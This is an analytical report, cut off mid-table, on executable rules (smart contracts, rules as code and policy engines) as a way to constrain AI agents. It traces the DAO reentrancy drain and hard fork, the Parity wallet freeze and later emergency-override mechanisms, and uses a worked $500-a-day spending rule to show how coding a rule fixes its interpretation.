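# Lessons from smart contracts and rules as code for constraining AI agents with executable law

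## What it means to turn a rule into running code

An executable rule is written as software that applies it without a person deciding each case. A parking garage whose barrier lifts only after payment uses one, and so does a bank whose computers decline a card at its limit. People apply most rules in law and business by reading the text, looking at the facts and deciding. Programmers, companies and governments have been turning more and more of these rules into software, and now that AI systems act on people's behalf, researchers and companies want to constrain those systems the same way.

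This report compares three kinds of executable rule: smart contracts, rules as code and policy engines. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite) that holds or moves assets when its conditions are met. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts instead of firms. Rules as code is the government practice of publishing or drafting legislation in a form computers can run. A policy engine is software outside an AI model that checks each action against written rules, often in a formal policy language, and allows or blocks it. Companies use policy engines on AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or payments. Some proposals go further. A "provable contract" would execute an AI's action only if the AI supplied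 a checked proof that the action obeys the rules, while "law-following AI" would obey laws that it reads and interprets in natural language.

### From the vending machine to Ethereum

The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s. His *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997) proposed building contract terms into hardware and software to make breaking them expensive. His model was the vending machine, which takes coins from anybody and dispenses the product and change without a clerk. It is safe enough to install as long as the till holds less than a break-in would cost. His earlier essay *Smart Contracts* listed card terminals and the networks banks use to clear payments as other forerunners.

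Szabo's longer example was a car bought on credit. A plain electronic lock keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out a lender who has the right to repossess the car. So the designer adds a back door for the lender that opens only after the borrower has missed payments for a set time and closes permanently after the final payment. Even then, the system would need exceptions for hardship and for safety. Szabo's safety example was that it shouldn't disable a car doing 75 on the freeway. He also observed that most contractual disputes involve an event that nobody foresaw or specified.

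What the scheme still lacked was a computer that neither party controlled. Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, came close: many computers keep the same ledger and check every entry, and users can attach short scripts to their coins, for instance to require two signatures out of three. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), in which the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed a more general system, listed what those scripts could not do. A coin was either spent or unspent and the script kept no other memory, so a rule as ordinary as a daily withdrawal limit was impossible. Ethereum gave each contract its own balance, its own lasting storage and a full programming language. A contract there has a simple life:

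1. **Deployment.** The author writes the program, compiles it into low-level code and sends it to the network in a transaction, for a fee. The code then has its own address on the blockchain.
2. **Call.** A user sends a signed transaction to that address, with any money and data the program needs and a ceiling on the number of computing steps the user will pay for.
3. **Execution.** Every computer that checks the new block of transactions runs the code and must reach the same result. If the steps run out, the network undoes every change except the fee. Otherwise the new balances join the record.

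*Introduction to smart contracts*, a page for developers on Ethereum's website, implements Szabo's vending machine in about twenty lines of code. The contract starts with 100 cupcakes, which only the owner can restock. Anyone can buy them, provided that enough remain and the buyer sends at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake. The code has two flaws. A buyer who sends five ether for one cupcake gets no change, because the code accepts any amount above the price. The owner also never gets paid, because the contract has no function for withdrawing the money. These flaws don't matter in a teaching example, but they would be permanent in a deployed contract.

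A smart contract is irrevocable by default because each computer on the network derives the balances by running the code on record. A person who edited one copy would arrive at different balances, and the rest of the network would reject them. Developers can make the rule changeable if they plan for it before deployment. The whitepaper describes a contract that stores the address of a second contract, which holds the working code. The address sits in changeable storage, so whoever may change it can in effect change the rule.

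Because results must be identical, a contract also cannot look up a price or the weather itself. It depends on an oracle, a feed that provides facts from outside the blockchain. In one of the whitepaper's examples, two parties each deposit 1,000 ether. After 30 days, one receives ether worth the original dollar value of a deposit and the other receives the rest, so whoever supplies the exchange rate determines the split.

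### Two readings of "code is law"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous, and he meant it as a warning. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that software regulates behaviour much as statutes do. The basic protocols of the internet carried data without checking who sent it or what it contained. That made speech hard to censor and child pornography hard to police. Programmers could change this, and the details would matter. One identification system might certify only that a visitor is an adult, while another might also reveal the visitor's name, address and profession. Because programmers make these choices, Lessig wanted the public to have a role in them, and he wanted constitutional values to limit software as they limit Congress.

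Blockchain circles later gave the phrase a nearly opposite meaning, that the code is the only agreement and whoever uses it has accepted whatever it permits. *Smart Contracts* (Bushansky, 2026) presents a scholarly version of this view, in which code is "the medium of mutual assent" and rights vest irrevocably the moment the contract is formed. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts*, written for general readers, makes the milder claim that two judges might read a paper contract differently, whereas a smart contract removes that possibility.

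Gerhardt and Thaw (2020), in *Bot Contracts*, accept much of the technical description but are less optimistic about it. They point out that if no person or court can reverse a transaction, a party who entered it because of fraud loses a defence that contract law would have provided. They prefer to call these programs "bot contracts" because they consider them neither smart nor, strictly speaking, contracts. Their premise that the transaction cannot be reversed seems too strong, since a court that cannot edit a blockchain can still order a person within its jurisdiction to pay the money back.

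The whitepaper gives the slogan little support. It describes contracts as "autonomous agents" that run when they receive a message, and advises against seeing them as something to be "fulfilled" or "complied with". On that description, the code determines what will happen to the money, but Ethereum's mechanics don't establish whether the people involved agreed to it.

### What governments mean by rules as code

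Governments came to the subject because most people encounter tax and benefit rules through software, and every agency, bank and payroll firm writes its own software from the same legal text. *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the OECD, distinguishes two senses of "rules as code". The first is an output, meaning any coded version of a rule that a computer can use, including the compliance software that companies already write for themselves. The second is a way of drafting, in which officials produce the text and the code together and the government publishes an official version of both. A statute on a website is not rules as code in either sense if a computer can display it but cannot act on it.

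In practice, the two approaches differ in who resolves an unclear phrase. A programmer at a payroll firm, working from a statute that parliament passed years ago, has to guess what the phrase means. The guess may create an interpretive gap, a difference between what a legal text means and what its coded version does. A programmer who works alongside the drafters can ask them, and they can still change the text. Mohun and Roberts acknowledged that this second approach had undergone only limited trials and that the legal status of the coded version was unresolved.

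One reason they gave for drafting more precisely was that machines could not yet handle ambiguity with full nuance. That was fair in 2020. Language models now propose interpretations of ambiguous text, and developers use them to translate natural-language rules into a formal language, a process called autoformalization. The resulting program still contains one interpretation, whether a person or a model picked it.

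### Deterministic, self-executing, irrevocable

A rule can have any one of three properties without the other two, though writers on smart contracts, including Bushansky, often treat them as a package. A rule is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, self-executing if it takes effect without anyone acting on the result, and irrevocable if nobody, including its authors, can change, pause or undo it once deployed.

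New Zealand's rates rebate calculator, which Mohun and Roberts describe, is deterministic but neither self-executing nor irrevocable. It tells low-income ratepayers how much of a rebate they can claim and takes them through the application, but it does not pay the rebate, and its owners can correct it. Like much of rules as code, it is not an executable rule by the strict definition. A payment filter that blocks whatever a language model classifies as suspicious is self-executing only. It acts without a human, but it may allow a request that it blocked the day before, and its operator can switch it off. Irrevocability alone is rarer. Germany's constitution comes close with a clause that forbids any amendment affecting the principle of human dignity. Nobody can remove that principle without replacing the whole constitution, but people have to apply it, and judges argue about what it requires.

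The distinction matters when something goes wrong. If a deterministic calculator contains a mistake, everybody gets the same wrong figure, but a clerk may still catch it. If the software also moves the money, the mistake takes effect before anyone checks it. A manager who finds out can then stop the program, unless it is irrevocable, in which case the mistake lasts.

### No vehicles in the park

Some of these mistakes are programming errors, and others come from the wording of the rule. The standard illustration of the second kind is from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable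 cases, which logic alone cannot decide. Hart wrote that someone must therefore take responsibility for deciding whether the toy car is a vehicle for the purposes of the rule.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" for the way ordinary legal words leave it unsettled whether they apply to some new cases. He borrowed the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had applied it to language in general, though *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that the two men were describing different things. Hart attributed the problem to lawmakers' aims as well as their words. Lawmakers do not know all the combinations of facts the future will bring, so their aims are partly unformed. Those who banned vehicles had decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience, but not whether it matters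 more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they had not thought of one. A drafter can still fix a rigid definition, but in Hart's words this settles "in advance, but also in the dark" how the rule applies to cases nobody has considered.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even the core of a rule was settled. Suppose people want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is undeniably a vehicle, but it arguably has nothing to do with a rule against vehicles in the park. As Schauer (2008) reconstructs the exchange, Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core, and he offered the truck as a counterexample.

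If a camera and an automatic gate control the park entrance, the program has to open the gate or keep it shut for every object that arrives. If it refuses only cars, buses and motorcycles, it will admit a tractor. If it refuses everything with a motor, it will turn away electric wheelchairs. The rule still has open texture, but the programmer has resolved it beforehand, perhaps without noticing, by choosing what happens in cases the list does not mention.

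Hart thought every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply to themselves and questions that officials settle later, and that the right mix varies by field. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on as long as the rule is plain, but nobody can list in advance everything that "reasonable care" requires. Mohun and Roberts likewise think the best rules to code are prescriptive ones that people use repeatedly. They add that a digital administration turns every rule into precise code anyway, so governments may as well do this openly. Their argument is persuasive where software would apply the rule regardless, but much less so where a person with discretion would otherwise apply it.

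### Five hundred dollars a day

Take an instruction that a company might give to an AI agent that buys supplies: "The agent may spend up to $500 a day with approved suppliers, except in an emergency." A new employee would understand it at once. As pseudocode it might look like this:

```
on payment_request(agent, supplier, amount):
    if emergency_flag is ON:          # the duty manager sets this
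        allow
    else if supplier not in approved_list:
        block
    else if paid_today(agent) + amount > 500:
        block
    else:
        allow

paid_today(agent):
    total of this agent's payments since 00:00 UTC
```

The English wording determines a few points. For example, "up to $500" includes exactly $500, so the test is "greater than". The coder chose nearly everything else.

| Question | What this code does | What the company may have meant |
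|---|---|---|
| What does an emergency suspend? | The cap and the supplier list | Only the cap |
| What is an emergency? | Whatever the duty manager flags | A written list, such as fire, flood or power failure |
| When does it end? | When someone remembers to turn off the flag | After a fixed number of hours |
| Can the agent split a payment? | Not within a day, but $500 just before midnight and $500 just after both pass | One invoice counts as one payment |
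| Do refunds count? | No; a returned $200 does not restore the allowance | The cap applies to net spending |
| Whose midnight? | UTC, which is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York | Midnight at the office |
| Who approves suppliers? | Anyone who can edit the list | The purchasing department, and never the agent |
| Whose $500? | Each agent's, so ten agents can spend $5,000 | The whole company's |
| When does the agent "spend"? | When the payment leaves | When it signs the order, which matters for subscriptions |

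The code can also fail for a purely technical reason. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the software may check both against the same running total and allow both, even if together they exceed the limit, unless the coder makes it handle them one at a time.

Most of these questions have defensible answers that someone could write down quickly, but "emergency" is harder to define. Suppose a pipe bursts on a Sunday, the only available plumber charges $800 and is not on the list, and the duty manager, who sets the emergency flag, is asleep. The code blocks the payment while the building floods. If the manager instead sets the flag and forgets to clear it, the agent can pay $40,000 to a stranger on Monday. A longer definition would catch some of these cases and, as Hart would have predicted, miss others.

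The whitepaper describes a savings wallet that handles much the same difficulty without defining an emergency. Alice alone can withdraw up to 1% of her funds a day, and Alice and her bank together can withdraw any amount. The bank alone can also withdraw up to 1% a day, in case Alice loses her key, but she can shut off that power if the bank turns out to be dishonest. The contract checks only who has signed for a large withdrawal, leaving people to judge whether it is justified.

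How much harm a wrong choice does depends on how the company uses the code. In a policy engine, an administrator who notices the New York problem can change the time zone that afternoon. If the company only publishes the lines as guidance for its purchasing clerks, a clerk can ignore an absurd result. In a smart contract that can't be upgraded, the agent's day will begin at 7 or 8 p.m. New York time for as long as the contract holds money.

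## The DAO drain of 2016 and its reversal

In the spring of 2016, investors put more than $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, a smart contract that its developers could not correct. The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a venture capital fund without a company or managers behind it. Investors received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance and share any profits. The German startup Slock.it had written the framework. Ethereum was still young, and the fund held around 15% of all the ether in existence.

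The DAO's published terms made its code the final authority. They placed the agreement in the program at a particular address on "the Ethereum blockchain" and provided that no "other document or communication may modify or add any additional obligations". *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019), by the law professor James Grimmelmann, reproduces the passage. Slock.it's English descriptions of the fund therefore had no force, although they were investors' only way to learn what the fund was for. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer's blog Hacking Distributed, complained that the program had no separate specification and hardly any comments.

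To get their money back, investors had to propose a "split", wait a week, and then move their share into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund running the same code, where the ether had to stay for another 27 days. In May, Sirer and two colleagues published a call for a moratorium on the fund. Sirer recalled in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (2026) that his first objection, before he had found any programming error, was that people could not get out.

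### How one balance paid out many times

The error was in the order of the steps in a split. Reduced to its essentials, the function looked like this:

```
split(caller):
    share = balance[caller]
    send share to the caller's child DAO
    send the caller any reward due     # the caller's own code runs here
    balance[caller] = 0
```

On Ethereum, a payment can go to another smart contract and run that contract's code before the sender's code has finished. An attacker could therefore write a contract that responded to the reward payment by starting another split. The first split had not yet reached its last line, so the recorded balance was unchanged and the fund paid again.

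Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, the attacker's share is 10, and the attacker's contract asks for three splits, each inside the one before:

| Moment | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether in the fund | Ether in the child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first split | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First payment | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second payment, inside the first split | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third payment, inside the second split | 10 | 70 | 30 |
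| The last lines finally run | 0 | 70 | 30 |

Sirer compares the fund to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. Programmers call the flaw reentrancy, because the caller re-enters a function that is still running.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so a single run could multiply the attacker's share only about thirty times before the last line reset the balance to zero. To get around this, the malicious contract transferred its tokens to a second account just before that line ran, so the fund zeroed a balance that was already empty. The attacker then moved the tokens back and repeated the cycle. The reward was almost nothing, since the fund had not yet invested in anything, but a payment of any size was enough to run the attacker's code.

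A colleague of Sirer's had warned of this kind of flaw in 2014, and programmers publicised it again more than a week before the attack, according to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*. Slock.it announced on 12 June that it had patched its framework and that no money in The DAO was at risk. The patch could not change the running contract, and investors would have had to vote to adopt a new version.

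The patch would not have been enough anyway. It recorded each reward before paying it, so a second request produced a reward of zero. But the fund still sent the zero payment, which ran the caller's code, and the split function reset the balance only afterward. Reviewers who read the two functions separately could find each acceptable and miss how they interacted. Hacking Distributed pointed out that even the designer of Solidity, the contract's language, had reviewed the code.

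### The drain and the open letter

On 17 June 2016 the attacker began to drain the fund at about $8 million an hour, and took some 3.6 million ether in total. Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it’s the good guys* puts their value at the time at around $60 million. Other accounts range from $40 million to $70 million. The lowest comes from Hacking Distributed, which published when the count stood at just over 2 million ether. The dollar value also depends on the hour, because the price of ether fell sharply during the attack. Morris's *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (2016) put the loss at about a third of the fund.

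The next day an open letter appeared on Pastebin, where anyone can post text anonymously. The writer claimed to be the attacker and to have found, after studying the code carefully, a feature that rewarded splitting with additional ether. The writer argued that the money was rightfully theirs under the contract's own terms, and that changing the blockchain to take it back would be a seizure. Nobody has proved that the attacker wrote the letter.

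The argument does not depend on who makes it. Hacking Distributed, which had no stake in the money, had made much the same argument a day earlier. Its post argued that calling something a hack requires a statement of what the program should have done, and that The DAO had none. In the post's view, the attacker had read the fine print better than the developers. If the attacker had instead lost money through a mistake, the post added, the developers would have kept it and called that the new world of programmable money.

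This seems right about the terms but too strong about the investors. Nobody who bought tokens thought that a holder of one share could take thirty. The code also contains evidence of that intention, because it sets a holder's balance to zero after a split, which would be pointless if repeated withdrawal were a feature. But the terms gave nobody the authority to draw that inference. Judges took up the question of whether a court would draw it in later cases.

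### Thirty-three days to respond

The investors had time to respond because of the slow exit that Sirer had criticised. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), posted on the day of the attack, explained that the ether was in a child DAO and that the attacker could not yet withdraw it. The 27-day wait applied to every child DAO, and nobody had designed it to catch thieves. According to Hacking Distributed, it would take another 34 days before a child DAO's tokens could be converted back to ether, so the attacker would have had to wait until mid-August. The wait also delayed honest investors, and those who fled into a child DAO were still at risk because it had the same flaw and the attacker could follow them.

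From 21 June, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether into child DAOs of their own, according to the timeline in BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*. This kept the ether from copycats, but the original attacker could still try to take it. The attacker had also voted for other people's splits, apparently to gain a foothold in the resulting child DAOs, and could use the same exploit there. The volunteers could do likewise in the attacker's child DAO. BitMEX describes how both sides could easily automate these attacks and keep splitting endlessly, so that nobody would ever recover the ether.

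On 24 June developers proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules that would have made miners (the operators who then assembled new blocks) refuse the attacker's transactions. They abandoned it within days, after researchers found that it would let anybody flood the network with long computations for free. Miners would have had to run each transaction to find out whether it involved The DAO, and could not have collected a fee for those they refused.

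The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects. The new software contained a one-time exception that overrode the balances of The DAO and its child DAOs, moving their ether to a refund contract from which token holders could withdraw it. The fork left everyone's other transactions in place, although some later accounts describe it as returning the blockchain to an earlier state.

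Supporters pointed to a vote on Carbonvote, a website that weighted each vote by the ether the voter held. About 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the votes represented less than 6% of all ether. The vote was not binding, and miners, exchanges and users made the effective decision by choosing which software to run. A large majority installed the new version, which took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Sirer celebrated with Buterin over a bottle of champagne, although his blog had published a warning in June that a rollback would send a terrible message.

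### The case for leaving the theft alone

A minority refused the new software and kept running the old rules, which left the ether with the attacker. Their blockchain became known as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned it on both chains, and every contract from before the fork was also on both.

The minority thought the refund went against the purpose of a blockchain. Hacking Distributed had asked how smart contracts are better than paper ones if people can reverse them. Disputes over paper contracts can at least go to courts, which hear both sides and give reasons. The DAO's investors had agreed in writing that only the code counted, and many of them would presumably have held the attacker to that agreement if the error had favored them.

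The decision also involved a conflict of interest. Around 15% of all ether was at stake, so many of the people deciding whether to refund the investors were investors themselves. Someone who lost a few thousand dollars to an equally clear programming error could not expect the same rescue, because no majority would rewrite the ledger for so little. A majority that can agree to take ether from a thief can also agree to take it from an unpopular owner.

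Supporters of the fork could answer that the attacker was about to own 5% of the currency, enough to unsettle the whole system, that a rule is of little use to people it has ruined, and that nobody had forced the minority to adopt the fork. These are good reasons for the 2016 exception, but they do not rebut the minority's main point that after one exception, people would have to judge the next request on its merits, as they do everywhere else.

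By 2026 Ethereum Classic was worth far less than 1% of Ethereum, by Sirer's estimate. That is weak evidence about who was right, since most developers had gone with the majority and taken the name with them. An attack in January 2019 is more telling. The attackers temporarily controlled most of Ethereum Classic's mining power, rewrote its recent history and spent about $500,000 twice. Ethereum Classic's supporters had kept the old chain to preserve an unalterable record, but the record had become cheaper to alter because fewer miners were protecting it.

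### Grimmelmann's argument that code is ambiguous

Grimmelmann uses the episode to dispute a common claim among supporters of smart contracts, that code removes the ambiguity of legal language. He starts with an American case in which a buyer and a seller disagreed about whether "chicken" meant a young bird fit for frying or any chicken. The court weighed dictionaries, trade usage and market prices and found evidence on both sides. A program seems different because a computer will run it in only one way.

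Grimmelmann replies that this is true once people have settled how the computer should run the program. In version 2.7 of the Python programming language, the expression 3/2 evaluates to 1, because the slash discards the remainder. In version 3.7, it evaluates to 1.5. Neither result is a malfunction. Python's developers changed the meaning of the slash, and each user decided whether to adopt the change. The text of a program cannot determine which version applies, and a manual or reference program has authority only because people have agreed to follow it.

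It is sometimes possible to prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, given fixed rules for the programming language. Such a proof cannot establish that the specification matches anything in the outside world, and if the community changes the language's rules, the proof no longer applies to the program that people actually run.

On a blockchain the dependence is stronger still, because users have a strong incentive to run whatever everyone else runs. A word like "chicken" changes its meaning slowly, and millions of speakers limit how far any two parties can misread it, but a blockchain community can change the meaning of every contract in a single day. Grimmelmann's best evidence is The DAO's own terms, which referred to "the Ethereum blockchain" when there was only one. After 20 July 2016 there were two, with different balances at the same address, and the terms,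 which were supposed to remove all doubt, did not settle which one the phrase referred to.

The case fully supports this part of his argument, but it fits less well with his further claim that the fate of the money depended on the disputed meaning of a programming language. On 17 June there was no such dispute. Every computer on the network ran the split function and got the same result, and the attacker, the developers and the miners who later reversed the outcome all agreed on what the code had done. The fork left the code's instructions and their interpretation unchanged and moved the money by a special rule. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the code was ambiguous, since a legislature can also cancel a clear contract by statute.

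Grimmelmann anticipates something like this. He writes that in law, one can change a contract's consequences while its words keep their meaning, but a program on a blockchain has no meaning apart from its effects, so changing its effects changes its meaning. One can accept that definition and still use separate words for the two problems here. The investors lost control of their money because the code was clear but wrong, and they got it back because the code was only as irrevocable as the network's users wanted it to be. Neither problem has much to do with Hart's toy car, a case that a rule's drafters never considered.

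His conclusion holds up better than the word "ambiguous". Sirer ends his 2026 essay by writing that technology "doesn't care about social consensus" and "only cares about code", although a few paragraphs earlier he describes how a social consensus overrode the code. The DAO was irrevocable for Slock.it and any single investor, who knew of the flaw and could not fix it, but a large enough majority of the network could override it. Doing so took a month of public argument and split the currency in two, so it was never a practical remedy for ordinary mistakes. Developers of later contracts more often gave a few people the power to pause or upgrade the code.

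### What became of the unclaimed money

Most investors collected their refunds, at one ether per 100 tokens. Most of the leftover money came from an account called extraBalance, which held what late buyers had paid above that rate. In June 2016 Hacking Distributed had described the account, then worth a few million dollars, as lost because nobody could transfer it to an upgraded version of the fund. The hard fork recovered it along with the rest, and a small group that included Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee, handled the cases that the automatic refund could not.

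The organisers had promised to spend any money still unclaimed after 31 January 2017 on smart contract security, but apparently forgot. DL News reported in *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* that a pseudonymous researcher called Fade found the promise while looking through old contracts. By January 2026, about 75,000 ether, worth more than $220 million, remained unclaimed. Green, Buterin and others set up TheDAO Security Fund to use it.

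Original owners can still claim most of the ether, so the fund stakes it and does not plan to give it away. Staking locks up the ether as a security deposit that helps run the network and earns a return. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) put the staked amount at about 69,420 ether, all from extraBalance, and the expected yield at $8 million a year. The first grants came that spring from a pool of 500 ether, then worth about $1.09 million, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026).

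Early in 2026, volunteers rescued more than 50 ether by exploiting a flaw in another contract left over from The DAO, where the ether had been exposed for a decade. Protos reported that any ether the owners did not claim would also go to security work.

By late November, a fall in the price had reduced the value of the 75,000 ether to about $116 million, and a second round of grants had been open since mid-September. *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the Security Alliance, which runs an emergency line for projects under attack, had raised about $47,000 of the $370,000 it wanted for three projects. None of the projects had reached the quarter of its target needed to qualify for money from the fund.

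## The Parity wallet freeze and the return of emergency powers

Less than a year and a half after the fork that refunded The DAO's investors, another programming error made more than half a million ether impossible to move, and this time Ethereum's users left it frozen. The ether was in multi-signature wallets designed by Parity Technologies, a company that made software for the network. These wallets were smart contracts that released money only when several people approved the payment, each with a private key (the secret that lets an account's owner sign transactions). Businesses liked them because a thief who stole one key could not empty them.

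### One library for 587 wallets

Parity had split the wallet into two parts. Each customer had a thin contract that held the ether and the list of owners, while a single shared contract, the library, held the code for nearly everything a wallet could do. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) describes how the parts fitted together. In simplified form:

```
wallet (one per customer, holds the ether):
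    on any request:
        run the library's code on this wallet's own records

library (one for everybody):
    initWallet(new_owners):
        if no owner is on record: record new_owners
    kill():
        if the caller is an owner: delete this contract
```

Parity added the check in `initWallet` after thieves stole $32 million from Parity wallets on 19 July 2017. The check was meant to stop anyone from setting up an existing wallet a second time and naming new owners. Parity deployed the corrected library on 20 July. But the library was itself a contract with its own storage, and Parity had never given it an owner, so anyone who called it directly, instead of through a wallet, would pass the check.

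A library doesn't need an owner or a delete function. According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*, the developers made the library from an audited wallet contract and changed as little as possible to stay close to the audited code. The library therefore kept a wallet's setup step and the self-destruct function for retiring a wallet. In August a contributor called 3esmit recommended a change that would have closed the gap, but Parity considered it a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a regular update.

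On 6 November a user called devops199 became the library's owner and deleted it. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in a report titled *anyone can kill your contract* on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. According to the post-mortem, the deletion froze 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at the following week's price, as well as other tokens. Neither the wallets' owners nor devops199 could get at the money. The founder of a startup with about $1 million in one of the wallets called the act deliberate.

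The balances were intact and the owners still had their keys, but the code for making a payment no longer existed. Each wallet had the library's address fixed in its code, so its owners could not point it to a replacement. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* argued that an upgrade mechanism could have switched the wallets to a safe version. That is a fair point against irrevocable code, but the accident also shows the danger of emergency controls. The delete function was itself an emergency control, and without it the library would have kept working, though with a stranger as its owner.

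### Why nobody restored the library

Bringing the library back required a hard fork, though a smaller intervention than the one in 2016. *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (Schoedon, 2018) proposed putting a patched copy at the old address. Afri Schoedon worked for Parity, and his proposal became known as EIP-999 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999). The fork would not have moved any ether. One supporter pointed out that the earlier fork had moved money from one account to another, whereas this one would only let people use what was already in their wallets. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer quoted in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, favoured recovery when it cost little relative to the sum, the owner was clear and the money was definitely stuck. He thought this case met all three tests.

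An informal poll in April 2018 went against the proposal by 55% to 39.4%, according to CryptoNewz's *Unresolved Ethereum Governance Debate*. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999* gives 330 votes against, 300 for and 9 neutral, probably because it counted voters rather than their ether. It also describes the voters as the victims. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* describes a poll open to other users too, and reports complaints that the victims could vote with their frozen ether. About 60% of the frozen ether was in the wallet of Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder, Gavin Wood. The proposal still lost, Parity said it would not split the blockchain, and no fork ever restored the library.

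In 2016, the DAO's attacker was weeks away from collecting about 5% of all ether, so doing nothing would have hurt everyone. The frozen Parity ether was roughly half a percent of the supply, and nobody was about to receive it. Leaving it frozen hurt its owners and, if anything, made everyone else's ether slightly scarcer.

Parity was also a less sympathetic applicant for help. It had misread a warning, and its own employee had written the proposed fix. In the forum thread *EIP-999*, one critic complained that nobody outside the company had formally audited the revised code and argued that a bailout would lead developers to expect another. People who had lost access to ether through their own mistakes asked why a well-connected company should be helped first.

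Schoedon noticed that the objections conflicted. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have created a standard procedure for recovering lost funds, and people had said that recoveries should be rare exceptions. When he proposed one exception, they said that everyone should have the same chance. Another participant divided the community into four camps: those who would accept neither proposal, only the general procedure, only the single rescue, or either one. If the first three camps had 30% each and the last had 10%, each proposal would get 40% and fail, although 70% of people favoured some kind of recovery.

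Alex Van de Sande, another Ethereum developer, told Bitcoin Magazine that enough users would stay on each side of a fork to keep two currencies alive. He believed the DAO fork, which had strong consensus, was "the last of its kind".

The owners have kept trying to recover their funds. *EIP-XXXX*, a draft written on their behalf since late 2025, would turn the rescue into an executable rule. It lists six conditions under which the network would restore any deleted library, without naming an address, and adds a consent procedure for the affected owners. Its supporters want a decision before a planned overhaul of Ethereum's storage, which could lead to the removal of dormant contracts. Two of the conditions require software to determine whether the destroyer had an "authorized relationship" to the library and whether the deletion exploited a flaw in its access controls, and the draft has to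 allow for an indeterminate answer. The rule is general in form but was written with one case in mind, and the first sceptic to reply predicted that developers would ignore it because of the precedent. The accident cannot recur in the same way, because a 2024 upgrade stopped the self-destruct instruction from deleting existing contracts.

### Replaceable code, pauses, delays and councils

If the network will not rescue a contract, its developers have to provide for repairs in advance. The most thorough method is to make the logic replaceable, as the whitepaper describes, by having one contract store the address of another and allowing that address to be changed. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) calls the first contract a "proxy". The proxy also holds the data, so an upgrade leaves users' balances in place. Parity's wallets were built almost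 this way, but nobody could change the address they stored.

Whoever can change a contract's code can replace it with code that sends out all the money. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026) describes how an attacker who phishes the administrator's key could install a malicious version and confiscate users' funds. According to *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), 14 incidents in which someone inserted malicious code cost $115 million. Contracts with replaceable code can also repeat Parity's original mistake, because they may be left uninitialised, a risk that *USCSA* (2025) lists as common.

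A pause function gives less power, letting certain accounts stop some or all of a contract's operations while people work out what is wrong. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) describe a natural comparison from November 2025, when an attacker exploited a flaw in pools run by the exchange Balancer. The team could pause each pool for a fixed period, after which the pool became unchangeable. The attack succeeded in older pools, where that period had expired, but the team paused newer ones and contained the loss. However, a pause can also stop honest users from withdrawing their money, and someone who steals the pause key may be able to keep that money frozen and demand a ransom.

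Time delays protect users from the people who hold the keys. A change takes effect only some days after it is announced, so users who object can leave first. The delay also applies to repairs. In September 2021 an update to the lending service Compound began to pay out far too many reward tokens, and its founder, Robert Leshner, told users that any correction had to go through a seven-day process. Some projects let emergency accounts bypass the delay to install new code, but then the delay no longer protects users from the holders of those accounts, who can do the most damage.

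A multi-signature council divides a power among several people and requires, say, four of six to sign before it can be used. This protects against one stolen key or one dishonest member, but an attacker can still compromise enough signers. In October 2024, attackers who had compromised hardware wallets (small devices that store keys offline) began taking about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council paused its contracts on three blockchains by 17:40, and the project had removed the compromised signers by 22:10.

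Some councils can confiscate tokens as well as halt a system. After the Balancer attack, the seven-member emergency council of another project, StakeWise, destroyed $20.7 million worth of StakeWise tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an account the project controlled. The council could have done the same to any holder. Afterward, the team started a vote to give up this power.

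Elem and Talmon compared 52 interventions for which they could verify the timing and outcome:

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
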